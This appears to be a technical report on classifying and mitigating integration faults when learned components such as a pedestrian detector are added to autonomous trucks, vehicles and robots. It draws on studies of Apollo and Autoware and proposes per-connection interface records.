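# Integration Faults When AI Components Are Added to Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems: Classification and Mitigation

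## What an integration fault is

An integration fault is a defect in how a system's components connect, or in the assumptions built into one component about another, rather than a defect inside a single component. The system can therefore fail even if every component passes its own tests. Pretschner and Gregor (2023) give the Mars Climate Orbiter as an example in *Understanding Integration Testing*. The spacecraft crashed because one component sent data in pound-seconds to another designed to receive newton-seconds, although either unit would have worked if both components had used it.

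AI components complicate integration in autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots. An AI component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the code that runs it, whereas people write the behaviour of conventional software by hand against a specification. Allsopp, Calford and colleagues (2021) found little guidance on integrating AI components with existing systems or with each other, so they developed a taxonomy of faults in *Assuring the Integration of Autonomy*, with defined categories and rules for assigning each fault to one. A fault's category should lead an engineer to a suitable mitigation. Broader guidance on autonomous systems has since appeared, including *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), now at version 1.1.

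A taxonomy can have several facets, or independent dimensions, such as where a fault lies and when someone introduced it. In *The landscape of software failure cause models*, Feinbube, Tröger and Polze (2016) used eight facets to sort 156 papers on why software fails. One facet was the thing at fault, with values such as code, interface, requirements and configuration. Many of the papers dealt only with defects in source code.

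### A yard truck with a new detector

An automated yard truck serves as an example. It is a driverless tractor that moves trailers between the parking rows and loading docks of a freight depot. Its planner, which is conventional software with hand-written rules, chooses the path and speed. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, feeds a separate emergency stop that brakes whenever something solid comes too close ahead. The owner now adds a learned pedestrian detector that uses camera images, so that the truck can slow early for a person instead of braking hard at the last moment. For every image, the detector sends the planner a list of people, with a position and confidence score for each.

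The planner depends on more than the list. An interface is everything one component relies on when it uses another: the format, meaning, timing and accuracy of the data, and the other component's behaviour on failure. The truck's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to operate: inside the depot fence, by day or night, in rain but not snow, at up to 15 km/h.

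Suppose a technician enters the wrong mounting angle for the camera. The wrong number is a fault, a defect that can put the system into a wrong state. It has no effect while the yard is empty. When a person walks into view, the truck's software holds the wrong position for that person, and this wrong state is an error. If the truck then does not slow down, it no longer delivers a required function, which is a failure. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as the truck rolling towards a person without slowing. The lidar may still stop the truck in time, in which case the hazard causes no injury.

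The chain repeats at each level of a system. Missing a person is a failure of the detector, but for the truck it is only an error until the truck behaves wrongly.

These definitions follow the dependability researchers Laprie and Avižienis. Standards disagree on what "fault" and "error" mean, so anyone who works with them has to check the definitions each time. Feinbube and colleagues point out that "error" in the IEEE software engineering glossary corresponds to what this report calls a fault. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) follows a later joint standard, in which an error can also be the human action that produces a wrong result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. Under that standard, the technician's slip is an error that precedes the fault. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021)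 keeps Laprie's definitions and warns that aviation standards may differ from them.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true or correct one. According to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, unforeseen operating conditions can cause such a discrepancy, as can a fault. That wording suits a learned detector fairly well, because the detector can miss a person even when no one can identify a defect.

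The standard defines a hazard more narrowly than the definition above, covering only harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, wanted it broadened because a driver may stop paying attention after overestimating what the assistance can do, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Likewise, no malfunction is involved when a yard worker steps in front of the truck because "it has a camera now".

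### Unsuitable designs and faulty connections

Pretschner and Gregor divide integration faults into two kinds, and a little notation shows where the division comes from. Let S be the specification of the system and S₁ to Sₙ the specifications of its components. Programmers write an implementation Iᵢ for each component, and unit tests suggest that every Iᵢ satisfies its Sᵢ. Someone connects the implementations, and the result does not do what S requires. If the parts are sound, two explanations remain:

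- The design is unsuitable: S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ ⇏ S. Components that all meet their specifications still do not add up to the required system. Pretschner and Gregor call this a design fault.
- The design is right, but the actual connection (a function call, a network, a cable) lacks a property that the design took for granted, for example that every message arrives. This is an interaction fault.

The truck's camera sits two metres behind the front bumper. The detector reports distances from the camera, but the planner treats them as distances from the bumper. Both components meet their specifications, because neither specification defined the starting point and each team chose its own. This mismatch is a design fault. An interaction fault would occur if the truck's network dropped the detector's messages whenever it filled up with lidar data.

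Mismatched units and formats therefore count as design faults rather than connection problems, because the components at either end are responsible for a message's content and encoding, and the channel only has to deliver it. Pretschner and Gregor judge that design faults predominate in pure software and that interaction faults matter more once hardware is involved. They offer no counts, but their view implies that interaction faults may matter more in a truck, which has a lot of hardware, than in pure software.

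They also exclude features that work well alone but badly together, such as two call-forwarding settings on different phones. They regard these as faults in the requirements of the larger system. That distinction is hard to apply to the truck, because the truck is the larger system and the team that adds the detector must also decide what happens when the detector disagrees with the lidar stop.

### What training data does to the specification

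All of this reasoning starts from components that meet their specifications. For the detector, "meets its specification" no longer has a clear sense.

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, show the difference by comparing tax software with an image-captioning system. A tax program might have separate modules for income, deductions and the printed return. Each module's result is right or wrong for the input it received, so an engineer can trace a wrong return to the module that caused it. Nobody would accept a tax program that got only 98 per cent of returns right.

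The captioning system chains an object detector, a language model and a ranker. It captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The object detector had reported, with low confidence, a blender that was not there. The language model had generated an implausible sentence, and the ranker had picked it despite the low score. All three components performed somewhat badly, but none broke a rule, because no rule defined a correct caption.

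A learned component's training data contains part of its requirements. According to *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the British defence laboratory Dstl, a set of labelled pictures partially expresses the requirement that pictures like these should count as cats. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) goes further and treats the data as the specification, which will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible camera image and lidar scan. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could fully specify "pedestrian" even in principle, because people understand such categories partly through examples. Partial rules are still possible, such as that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, and software can use that rule to reject some false detections.

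Some wrong outputs are then normal, so a detector can miss a person in one image out of a thousand without being defective. If the planner was written as if the detector never missed anyone, it contains an integration fault, because its design relies on a false assumption about another component. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) applies the same thinking to the assurance case, the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The integration part of the argument must address wrong inputs to the learned component, wrong outputs from it, and assumptions from its development that may stop being true in operation.

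Kästner and colleagues warn against making too much of the contrast with conventional software, most of which has informal or partial specifications, or none on paper. Engineers cope because they can write a missing requirement when a dispute comes up, such as "distances run from the front bumper", but they can't write an equivalent requirement for recognising a person.

### A test by repair

When a specification does not show where the fault lies, engineers can often find it by considering possible repairs. If changing the model's connection to the rest of the system, or an assumption elsewhere in the system, would remove the failure without any change to the model, there is an integration fault.

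Defining a fault by its repair has a formal precedent. In *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016) define a part of a program as a fault if some replacement for it makes the program strictly more correct. In the simplest case, this means the new program meets the specification on every input where the old one did, and on at least one more.

The two-metre offset is a clear example of an integration fault. If the planner is set to stop the vehicle 1.5 metres short of a person, the vehicle would reach the person half a metre before its stopping point, unless the lidar stop triggered first. Subtracting two metres in the code between the detector and the planner fixes the failure. More training would not have helped, because the model had located the person correctly.

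The subtraction could go in either the detector's output code or the planner's input code. Diallo and colleagues describe the same situation in a loop that should add up elements 1 to N of a list but adds elements 0 to N−1. Either moving the loop's bounds by one or reading element i+1 in place of element i fixes the fault, but making both changes brings it back. On the truck, if both teams subtract two metres, the planner places everyone two metres too near. Someone has to decide which team makes the correction and tell the other.

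Retraining the model can also fix some integration faults. Suppose a person walks past a dark trailer at dusk, and the detector loses them for a few images at a time. The planner uses only the latest image, so the truck speeds up in the gaps. Engineers could remove this failure by retraining the model on images taken at dusk until it no longer loses the person there. They could also remove it without changing the model, by having the planner keep a person in memory for two seconds after the last sighting. By the test, this is an integration fault, but the model also has a weakness, and an incident record should include both.

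If there is money for only one of the two, it is better spent on the planner, because retraining reduces the number of misses but leaves the planner's assumption false. Salay and colleagues similarly argue that where safety demands are high, better training data alone will probably not reduce the error rate enough, so the standard should require fault-tolerant software.

The test can classify too many failures as integration faults, because with enough extra safeguards the rest of a system can make up for almost any bad component. Pretschner and Gregor face this problem in ordinary software and rely on the intuition that a component is at fault when the others could fix the problem but should not have to. For a detector, a stated miss rate helps locate the fault. If the detector's developers promised one miss in a thousand images and it misses one in twenty inside the operational design domain,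 the planner's developers could reasonably rely on the promise, and the main fault is in the model. If nobody stated a miss rate, the interface was incompletely specified.

Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya applied a what-if rule of this sort to 20 interviews with practitioners in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021). They counted a problem as a mismatch only if someone had made a wrong assumption about part of the system and shared information would have prevented the problem. Having too little data to train a model properly did not count. They found 140 mismatches, and the largest group, 36 per cent, concerned the trained model that data scientists hand over to software engineers. The rule carries over to trucks and aircraft, but the percentages may not, because the interviewees were the researchers' own contacts and worked on machine learning systems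 in general.

### Whether learned components fail in a new way

ISO 26262 requires engineers to analyse how faults lead to failures. One of its methods is failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail and the effects of each. Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that machine learning introduces new types of fault but no new types of failure. The new faults, which hand-written code does not have, include a wrong network structure, a flawed learning algorithm and a bad training set. But such a fault can only raise the component's error rate, and the resulting failure is an incorrect output for some input, as in most software failures. Salay and colleagues concluded that the existing failure analysis applies unchanged.

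By contrast, *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes "a new class of failure", in which the component reasons wrongly, often because operational data differ from the training data. Khlaaf considers failure mode and effects analysis unsuitable for AI systems because it was developed for hardware parts that fail at random and at measurable rates.

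Part of this disagreement is about terminology. Salay and colleagues are right that a shift in the data explains why an output is wrong, and that a missed pedestrian is the same failure to the planner whatever caused it. But the planner's designers need to know more about a failure than its form, so it does not follow that the analysis can stay the same. Their 2017 paper describes error rates and unstable training among the properties of machine learning but does not use them at this step.

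The designers first need to know the detector's error rate. At ten images a second, a detector that errs on one image in a thousand errs 36 times an hour. The usual safeguard is a monitor, a simpler function that checks inputs or outputs while the system runs and triggers a response. The response is often a fallback, which replaces the normal behaviour when the monitor rejects it. Halting the truck is a good fallback for a bug that appears twice a year, but if the truck halted 36 times an hour, the depot would soon disconnect the monitor. Dstl also criticises systems that spend most of their time safely at a standstill.

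Errors also come in clusters, because a cause such as low sun in the lens lasts for more than three images. If misses were independent, the chance of a miss in all of any three given consecutive images would be one in a billion, and a planner that ignored gaps shorter than that would look safe. Fault injection, which deliberately introduces faults to see how the system responds, will not show how it handles clusters if the tester deletes detections one at a time.

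Separate sensors can also fail together, as when heavy spray blinds the camera and the lidar at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent channels fail for one shared reason. ISO 26262, as quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, distinguishes it from a cascading failure, in which one element's failure makes another fail. Salay and colleagues propose redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, whose disagreement reveals a mistake. This check can miss common-cause failures, because two recognisers that go wrong for the same reason will agree.

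It is also impossible to list in advance the images on which the detector will fail, whereas a programmer who finds a bad branch in the planner can work out which inputs reach it. The National Academies report describes a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background, a condition no one would have written into a test plan. Retraining the detector can produce a different model even with the same procedure and data, so a list of its known blind spots may then be out of date.

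## Listing the connections between the AI component and the rest of the system

The first task when adding an AI component is to list every connection between it and the rest of the system, because engineers won't test a connection they haven't listed. They can make this list complete for the yard truck's detector, even though they cannot predict every image on which the detector will fail.

The inventory depends on where the component begins and ends. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) counts three parts as the component: the data pipeline that turns incoming data into inputs for the model, the trained model and, in some systems, code that converts the model's output into the form the next component needs. On the truck, the pipeline corrects lens distortion and shrinks each image. The model draws a rectangle around each person, and the output code uses the camera's height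 and angle to calculate where that person is standing. An inventory that covered only the model would omit the settings file where a technician can enter the wrong camera angle.

The list of people goes first to a tracker, which is hand-written code at the planner's input. The tracker matches the people in each new list with those it already holds, and its two-second memory covers short gaps in detection.

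### How Apollo connects its models

A commercial driving system has many more connections than the truck. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, studied version 5.0 of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu with about 620,000 lines of code. Apollo loads its trained models from files, so they searched the code for the file extensions that each machine learning framework uses, then removed duplicates and outdated models by hand. For each remaining model, they found the code that runs it and traced the model's input back to a sensor or another model, and its output forward to the next module. A safety engineer can list the connections the same way, but should follow the output all the way to the brakes and steering.

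They found 28 models, which detect traffic lights, lane lines and obstacles and predict where other road users will go. These models feed one another in three ways:

- One model's entire output becomes another's input. A first model finds the traffic lights in an image, and one of three others, depending on the shape of the light, reads the colour.
- One model's output corrects another's. Apollo uses the detected lane lines to calibrate the camera, and the calibration then adjusts the positions of obstacles.
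- Several outputs together form one input. To predict a vehicle's path, Apollo combines the vehicle's past movement with the lane lines.

In Apollo, lane lines affect obstacle positions, so retraining the lane model can change where the system places a pedestrian. This connection would be easy to miss in a simple diagram, which may show the lane and obstacle detectors as separate branches.

Hand-written code handles much of the processing between the models. Some of it removes impossible results, such as a traffic light whose rectangle has a negative area. Other code discards results with low confidence scores. The default cut-off is 0.95 for one type of lane model, 0.4 for obstacles in camera images and 0.1 for clusters of lidar points. The code therefore keeps an obstacle with a score of 0.3 if the lidar detected it but discards it if the camera did. The scores have no common scale, so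 anyone who replaces a model has to check the cut-off as well.

Apollo also has trackers that fill gaps and smooth out errors. The obstacle tracker matches new detections to known objects using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall pairing. It then estimates each object's motion with a Kalman filter, which weighs a prediction from past movement against the new measurement. The traffic light tracker applies rules, for example that yellow does not turn directly to green. If the colour model gives no colour a probability above 0.5, Apollo reports the light as "black", meaning unknown. The tracker can then substitute the colour detected a moment earlier. A programmer who took "black" to mean that the light was off would misread correctly formatted data.

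Some connections involve stored data. Apollo looks up traffic lights in a high-definition map, a detailed record of lanes, signs and signals, and some of its prediction models use the map too. Peng and colleagues warn that an outdated map could be a single point of failure. A configuration file sets which of four camera models detects obstacles. An inventory should include the map and the file, since changing either can alter the vehicle's behaviour even if the code stays the same.

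The researchers also replayed about ten seconds of recorded driving, which contained 4,418 internal messages. Engineers can use a log like this to check an inventory, because any type of message that appears in the log but not in the inventory is a connection that someone forgot to list. One short log isn't enough, because the replay ran only 35.5 per cent of the functions in the parts of Apollo that contain the models. Apollo's automated tests also ran only 21.5 per cent of the lines in the whole system.

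Apollo has changed a great deal since then, so the count of 28 models is out of date. *Moving Forward* (Wang, Maleki and colleagues, 2024) describes version 9.0, which kept the division into perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. It also kept the two-step reading of traffic lights and both types of lane model. According to the notes on earlier versions in Apollo's *Release 11.0*, version 9.0 replaced the default obstacle detectors for lidar and camera.

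Version 10.0 of Apollo added camera-only models that locate objects in a view from above or predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied (Gopal, 2024). They process five images a second on one Orin vehicle computer, so a tracker designed for ten would have to allow for the lower rate. The same version monitors the whole chain from the sensors to the chassis and can respond to a problem with a warning, gentle braking or emergency braking. This added a connection from every monitored module to the monitor, and another from the monitor to the brakes. Version 11.0 makes it easier for developers to fine-tune the supplied models on their own data, so two vehicles with the same version of Apollo may contain different models.

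### Patterns in other software

Apollo is a single system, but Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,928 open-source systems from the code-hosting site GitHub in *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*. They began with 405,091 projects written mainly in Python that used at least one of three popular machine learning libraries, then removed copies, projects with fewer than 100 stars (a measure of popularity) and projects with under 5,000 lines of Python. They used scripts to measure all of the remaining systems and classified a random sample of 160 by hand. Within that sample, they examined the code of 26 end-user applications, spending at most two hours on each.

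Most of the code was conventional. On average, 34 per cent of a system's functions involved machine learning, compared with 24 per cent in the classified systems that applied machine learning to a real-world problem. Only a third of the systems had any unit tests, and in those the tests directly called a median of 6 per cent of the functions. The true testing figures may be somewhat higher, because the scripts looked only for tests written with one of Python's testing frameworks.

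Of the 26 applications, 23 used more than one model. Sens and colleagues sorted the arrangements into four patterns, and a single application could have several. Each pattern adds something to an inventory:

| Pattern | Applications | What to add to the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative models for the same task | 15 | The setting or code that chooses the model |
| Independent models for unrelated tasks | 7 | Any computer or memory they share |
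| One model feeds the next | 7 | The data passed on, and any code in between |
| Code or another model joins several outputs | 2 | The rule for combining them |

The developers had mostly improvised these connections. One program that detects falls used 19 if-statements to choose between models, and some programs scattered steps such as image normalisation across their code. If such a step is outside the model's own files, a team that takes over only those files will feed the model incorrectly prepared images.

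The counts are weak evidence about vehicles, because the sample included chatbots and image editors. Apollo would not have qualified for the sample, because most of its code is in C++. The similarity to Apollo's arrangements is not independent confirmation either, since the researchers started from the patterns in the Apollo study.

*Towards ML-Integration and Training Patterns for AI-Enabled Systems* (Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues) gives an example much closer to the truck, a student race car that follows a track marked by coloured cones. One model finds cones in camera images, another finds them in lidar scans, and a further component merges the results. The camera model outputs a colour and a rectangle in the image, while the lidar data consist of distances. To match the two, the merging code needs information about how the camera and lidar are mounted relative to each other. Neither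 model outputs that information, so an inventory of the models' outputs alone would miss it.

### What end-to-end models change

In a modular driving system, separate components handle sensing, perception, planning and control. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with an end-to-end design, in which one learned module turns sensor data directly into control commands. A vision-language-action model, a related design common in robotics research, turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements.

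If one model replaced the truck's detector, tracker and planner, the connections between those three would disappear. The team would no longer have to agree on the point distances are measured from or how long to keep a person in memory. Wang and colleagues write that a single model also gives errors less opportunity to build up from module to module, but they consider modular systems easier to interpret and maintain.

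The outer connections would remain. The model would still need camera images at the right rate and from the right angle, and the brakes would need commands in the right units. The lidar stop would have to override the model, and any monitor or fallback would need a way to take control. A vision-language-action model would add an interface for instructions. Someone would have to record which instructions the model accepts and whether its output is a target position or a change from the current one.

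The truck's designers would also lose the ability to have a monitor compare the detector's list of people with the lidar data. Without that list, a monitor could check only the model's inputs and outputs, unless the model also provided intermediate results. InterFuser, one of the end-to-end systems in the review, does this by producing maps of nearby objects along with the planned path, and these maps can help keep the vehicle safe.

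A system labeled "end-to-end" can still have connections that belong in the inventory. Wang and colleagues apply the label to the system that Tesla presented in 2021, but in their description a vision module passes a representation of the surroundings to a separate planner. Their review also mentions an early end-to-end system from the chip maker Nvidia that learned only from steering signals, so another part of the car had to control the speed.

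### What to record for each connection

For the truck, the engineers start the inventory at the detector. They trace its inputs back to the camera, the camera's settings file and the clock that timestamps each image, and its outputs forward to the tracker, the planner and the brakes. They then add whatever the detector shares with other components, including the onboard computer, the power supply and the network that also carries lidar data. The list also includes people, such as the depot staff who clean the lens.

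Each connection gets a record with eight fields:

- **Meaning and units:** what each value stands for, including what counts as a person.
- **Coordinate frame:** where distances start and which way the axes point.
- **Rate and maximum delay:** how often data arrive and how old they may be when the receiver uses them.
- **Confidence:** what a score means, how the developers checked it and which results they discard before sending.
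- **Conditions of validity:** the circumstances in which the other entries hold.
- **Failure signal:** what the receiver gets when the sender has no usable result.
- **Version:** the exact model, code and settings that the record describes.
- **Owner:** the person who must keep each assumption true and tell the others if it changes.

The teams at the two ends of a connection should each fill in their half of the record separately and then compare answers. If one team writes both halves, it will probably repeat its own assumption, and a review could then miss the truck's two-metre error.

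Research at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute supports most of these fields. In *Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems*, Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt (2019) trace many problems to a division of labour. A data scientist trains the model, a software engineer builds it into a system, and operations staff run and monitor the result. The three often work separately and use different terms, and the researchers expected them to belong to three different organisations in the public sector. The truck could easily have the same arrangement, with a supplier providing the detector, a manufacturer providing the planner and a depot running both.

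In the institute's later interview study, Lewis and colleagues found that the largest group of mismatches concerned the trained model. Of these, 17 per cent involved missing test cases or test data, 17 per cent missing specifications, 14 per cent unstated limitations, and 14 per cent missing guidance on how to interpret the output. One software engineer had never managed to get a description of the components or a reasonable test to run on them. When data scientists did hand over test data, it often lacked faulty inputs and inputs unlike the training data.

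The roles also differed in what they considered most important. In a follow-up survey with 31 responses, data scientists gave the highest rating to evaluation results such as error rates, while software engineers gave it equally to test cases, the model's limitations and the interpretation of its output. A supplier who sends the truck's manufacturer only an accuracy figure may therefore believe they have delivered the important part.

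All 31 respondents considered the format and meaning of operational data important or very important, yet the interviews had produced only three mismatches of that kind. Lewis and colleagues suggest that many organisations already know their operational data well, but that familiarity cannot be assumed for a truck with a newly fitted camera. None of their 34 subcategories covers coordinate frames, understandably, since the interviews were about machine learning in general and the problem is specific to machines that move. The case for including a coordinate-frame field therefore rests on examples such as the two-metre error.

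Some entries allow an automatic check. Lewis and colleagues proposed in 2019 to store such information in a machine-readable form and write each possible mismatch as a rule. For the truck, one rule would be:

t(detector) + t(network) > t(max)

Here t(detector) is the time from taking an image to sending the list of people, t(network) is the time the list takes to arrive, and t(max) is the greatest age the tracker accepts. If the first two are 120 and 30 milliseconds and the limit is 200, the total is 150 milliseconds and there is no mismatch. If the depot later installs a slower computer and the detector needs 180 milliseconds, the total rises to 210 and a script can report the mismatch before the truck moves. At 15 km/h, the truck travels about 83 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, and the planner's developers can use this distance to judge whether the limit is strict enough.

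A script cannot determine what should count as a person. It cannot check whether an entry is true either, so the 2019 proposal also included finding out who can supply each value and how someone else can confirm it.

### The truck's record

For the connection from the detector to the tracker, a first version of the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning and units | One item per person on foot, with a position on the ground in metres. People inside vehicle cabs do not count. |
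| Coordinate frame | Distances start at the centre of the front bumper. The detector's output code subtracts the two metres between camera and bumper. |
| Rate and maximum delay | Ten lists a second, each with the time of its image. The tracker rejects lists more than 200 milliseconds old. |
| Confidence | From 0 to 1. In tests at the depot, about 80 per cent of detections with scores near 0.8 were people. The detector discards scores below 0.3. |
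| Conditions of validity | People 3 to 40 metres from the bumper and at least half visible, by day or night, in dry weather or rain. |
| Failure signal | |
| Version | Model 2.1, output code 1.4, camera settings of 3 March. |
| Owner | Detector team: coordinates, confidence and conditions of validity. Planner team: the 200-millisecond limit. Depot maintenance: the camera's angle. |

The record looks complete, but a fault can go unnoticed because one field is empty. Suppose a loose connector damages the camera's images. The detector's pipeline cannot read them, so it skips the model and sends an empty list with the current image's time. The tracker gets the same message when the yard is empty. After two seconds it deletes the person it was following, and the planner lets the truck speed up, leaving only the lidar stop to protect the person. A test of format and timing would not detect the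 fault, because every list has the right format and arrives on time.

To fill in the field, the two teams have to decide what the detector should send when it has no result. They could add a status to every list. An empty list marked "valid" would mean that the detector found nobody. If the status were "no result", the tracker would keep the people it was already tracking and the planner would stop the truck. The entry also needs to cover a crash, when the detector would send no status at all. The tracker should treat, say, 300 milliseconds without a message as "no result" too.

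## Faults between an AI component and conventional software

Each entry in the truck's record is an assumption that one team makes about the other team's component. Faults between an AI component and conventional software fall into five categories, depending on what the wrong assumption concerns: the meaning of the data, their timing, the conditions the AI component can handle, the response to a wrong output, or which component's decision takes precedence. Any of the five can make a truck brake late for a person, so an engineer who blames the model by default may retrain it without fixing the fault.

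### Meaning mismatch

In a meaning mismatch, two components interpret the same data differently, for example their units, coordinates, class names or confidence scores. The truck's two-metre offset is one such mismatch. The data have the right format, so no check rejects them and the error spreads into every later calculation that uses them.

The mismatch can also occur before the data reach the model. *ML-EXray* (2021) measured how much accuracy image classifiers lose when software prepares images differently than in training. Supplying the colours in the order blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue lowered accuracy by 7 to 19 per cent, depending on the model. A different method of resizing the image changed accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent. The model still returns a label for every image, so the only symptom is lower accuracy, which looks like poor training. The truck's owner would find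 that the detector met its promised miss rate at the supplier's office but missed more people in the yard.

Coordinates cause similar trouble. *PHYSFRAME* (2021) describes a tool that looks for coordinate errors in the source code of robots built with the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. In real projects, the tool found 17 inconsistent uses of coordinate frames and 12 errors in the tree that relates the frames to each other. Many of the problems were missing frames, where developers had published a value such as a position without saying where its coordinates started. Six bugs remained in reused copies of projects after the original developers had fixed them in their own versions.

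The pattern of the errors is often the best clue. A model's mistakes vary from image to image, so if the detector and the lidar disagree by two metres about where every person is, in all weathers, the starting point for one set of measurements is probably wrong. A wrong angle is harder to recognise because the error grows with distance, which makes the detector seem bad at long distances. If the camera points one degree to the side of the angle in its settings file, the sideways error is 9 centimetres for a person 5 metres away and 70 centimetres for a person 40 metres away.

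Other mismatches stop the software. *Txt2Sce* (2025) reports simulated tests of Autoware, another open-source driving system. When the car started in the opposite lane, the planner for the whole route produced several paths, and their identification numbers did not match those in the planner for the next stretch of road. Autoware entered an endless loop and never set off. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, describe crashes that occur when a model's output does not fit the next component's input. A crash is easier to notice than the truck's offset, because the offset does not stop the truck.

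### Timing faults

In a timing fault, a result arrives too late, out of order or at a rate the receiver was not designed to handle. The receiver's developers assumed that the latest message describes current conditions.

Suppose the depot wants to raise the truck's speed limit from 15 to 18 km/h, which is 5 m/s. Let v be the speed, a the braking (2.5 m/s²) and t the delay between taking an image and starting to brake. The stopping distance is:

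d = vt + v²/(2a)

Braking alone takes 5²/(2 × 2.5) = 5 metres. A delay of 0.3 seconds increases the stopping distance to 6.5 metres, and a delay of 0.8 seconds increases it to 9 metres. If the detector first registers a person 8 metres ahead, the truck stops 1.5 metres short with the 0.3-second delay. With the 0.8-second delay, it hits the person at about 2.2 m/s (8 km/h) unless the lidar stop acts in time. The longest delay that avoids contact is 0.6 seconds.

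At the old limit of 15 km/h, the truck would have stopped in 6.8 metres even with the longer delay. The fault could therefore go unnoticed for months and then cause an injury in the week the limit changes, and investigators might well blame the new limit.

The calculation also assumes full braking from the start. After 0.8 seconds the truck has covered 4 of the 8 metres, but a planner that treats the old distance as current will base its braking on all 8 and may brake too gently.

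The tracker's 200-millisecond limit should catch such a delay, but not if the detector's output code stamps each list with the time it was sent instead of the time the image was taken. When the onboard computer is busy, images wait in a queue for more than half a second, and the resulting lists get current timestamps. The log shows ten lists a second, all of which appear new. The position error grows with the truck's speed and disappears when the truck is stationary, so a technician who parks it in front of a dummy and measures the distance will find nothing wrong.

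Sanghi (2026), in *Integration failures that only appear on real vehicles*, describes the same symptom from experience with industrial vehicles, where a vehicle brakes late even though the software reports no failure. Tests can miss the problem because replaying a recorded drive repeats only one order of events, and simulations usually have cleaner timing than a vehicle. Average processing times can also look acceptable on a test bench, which does not reproduce a burst of sensor data arriving while logging, network traffic and health checks compete for the same memory. This is one engineer's account, with no counts of such failures.

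Code that handles late data can be wrong. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) describes software that received signals from its own perception and from an external source. The code was supposed to delete perception data that were too old, but it deleted the external signals and kept the outdated data. The repair changed one variable name.

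Updates can happen at the wrong rate even if no single message is late. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that was supposed to recalculate its path continuously but did so only at the start of a task. When new obstacles appeared, it hesitated and retreated for a long time, which an observer could easily have mistaken for the behaviour of an overcautious planner.

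### Unsupported input

An unsupported input is one unlike the data developers used to build the AI component. A trained model usually returns an answer for any image of the right size, whatever the image shows. A fault occurs when the rest of the system treats the answer to an unsupported input as valid.

The truck's designers excluded snow from its operational design domain, but the camera and detector keep running when it snows. The status field that the two teams added to each list does not help, because "valid" means only that the model ran. An empty list can therefore mean either that the yard is empty or that the detector missed objects in the snow.

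Unsupported inputs can also occur inside the operational design domain. The record covers only people who are at least half visible, and a worker crouching behind a pallet on a dry afternoon may be less visible than that. If the planner's developers read "by day or night, in dry weather or rain" but overlooked the visibility condition, they would rely on the detector in a situation its developers never said it could handle.

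The problem grows when a whole system is moved to a new environment. *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting Autoware from public roads to large dump trucks on building sites, which have dust, rough terrain, a constantly changing layout and objects rarely found on roads. It identifies gaps in sensing, mapping, localisation, perception, planning and control. Because these gaps extend far beyond object detection, retraining a detector on pictures of building sites would not be enough. For example, a day's digging can make a map out of date even though the software that reads it has no bug.

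The yard truck's lidar stop might brake for a dust cloud as if it were solid, while the camera lost sight of a person standing behind the dust. The log would show a hard stop with nobody on the detector's list, and depot staff might conclude that the detector was right and the lidar too sensitive.

Confidence scores are a poor guide here. According to the record, about 80 per cent of detections with scores near 0.8 were people in tests at the depot, but there is no reason to expect the same in snow. A more useful sign is a change that coincides with a date, a place or the weather, such as every truck in the yard reporting half as many people on the same morning. Someone who looks at only one missed person will probably attribute it to the detector's normal error rate.

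### Unhandled wrong output

The detector will also make mistakes on ordinary images in good weather. If the rest of the system has no safe response to these mistakes, the fault is an unhandled wrong output.

Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, recorded several examples on public roads. They drove a Volkswagen van running an adapted version of Autoware for 236 kilometres over 26 rides in September 2025. A safety driver or remote operator took over 30 times. In eight of those cases, the software had lost track of an object that was still there. One of these objects was a bus directly ahead, and when it disappeared from the data, the planner accelerated into the space the bus occupied.

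The van's planner treated a missing detection as free space, as the yard truck's planner did before the tracker gave it a two-second memory. In the log, the van planner's decision looks correct for the data it received, so an investigator who examines only the planner will find no defect and blame the perception software alone.

The van's results with traffic lights show that even a low error rate can cause takeovers. It passed 312 of 316 lights (98.7 per cent) without one. At three of the other four, the classifier read a red light as green or off, and at the fourth it failed to recognise a green light. Because a few misclassified images in a row were enough to cause a takeover, Seegert and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of images were misclassified. That rate could be acceptable in many applications, but here it led to four takeovers in just over six hours of driving.

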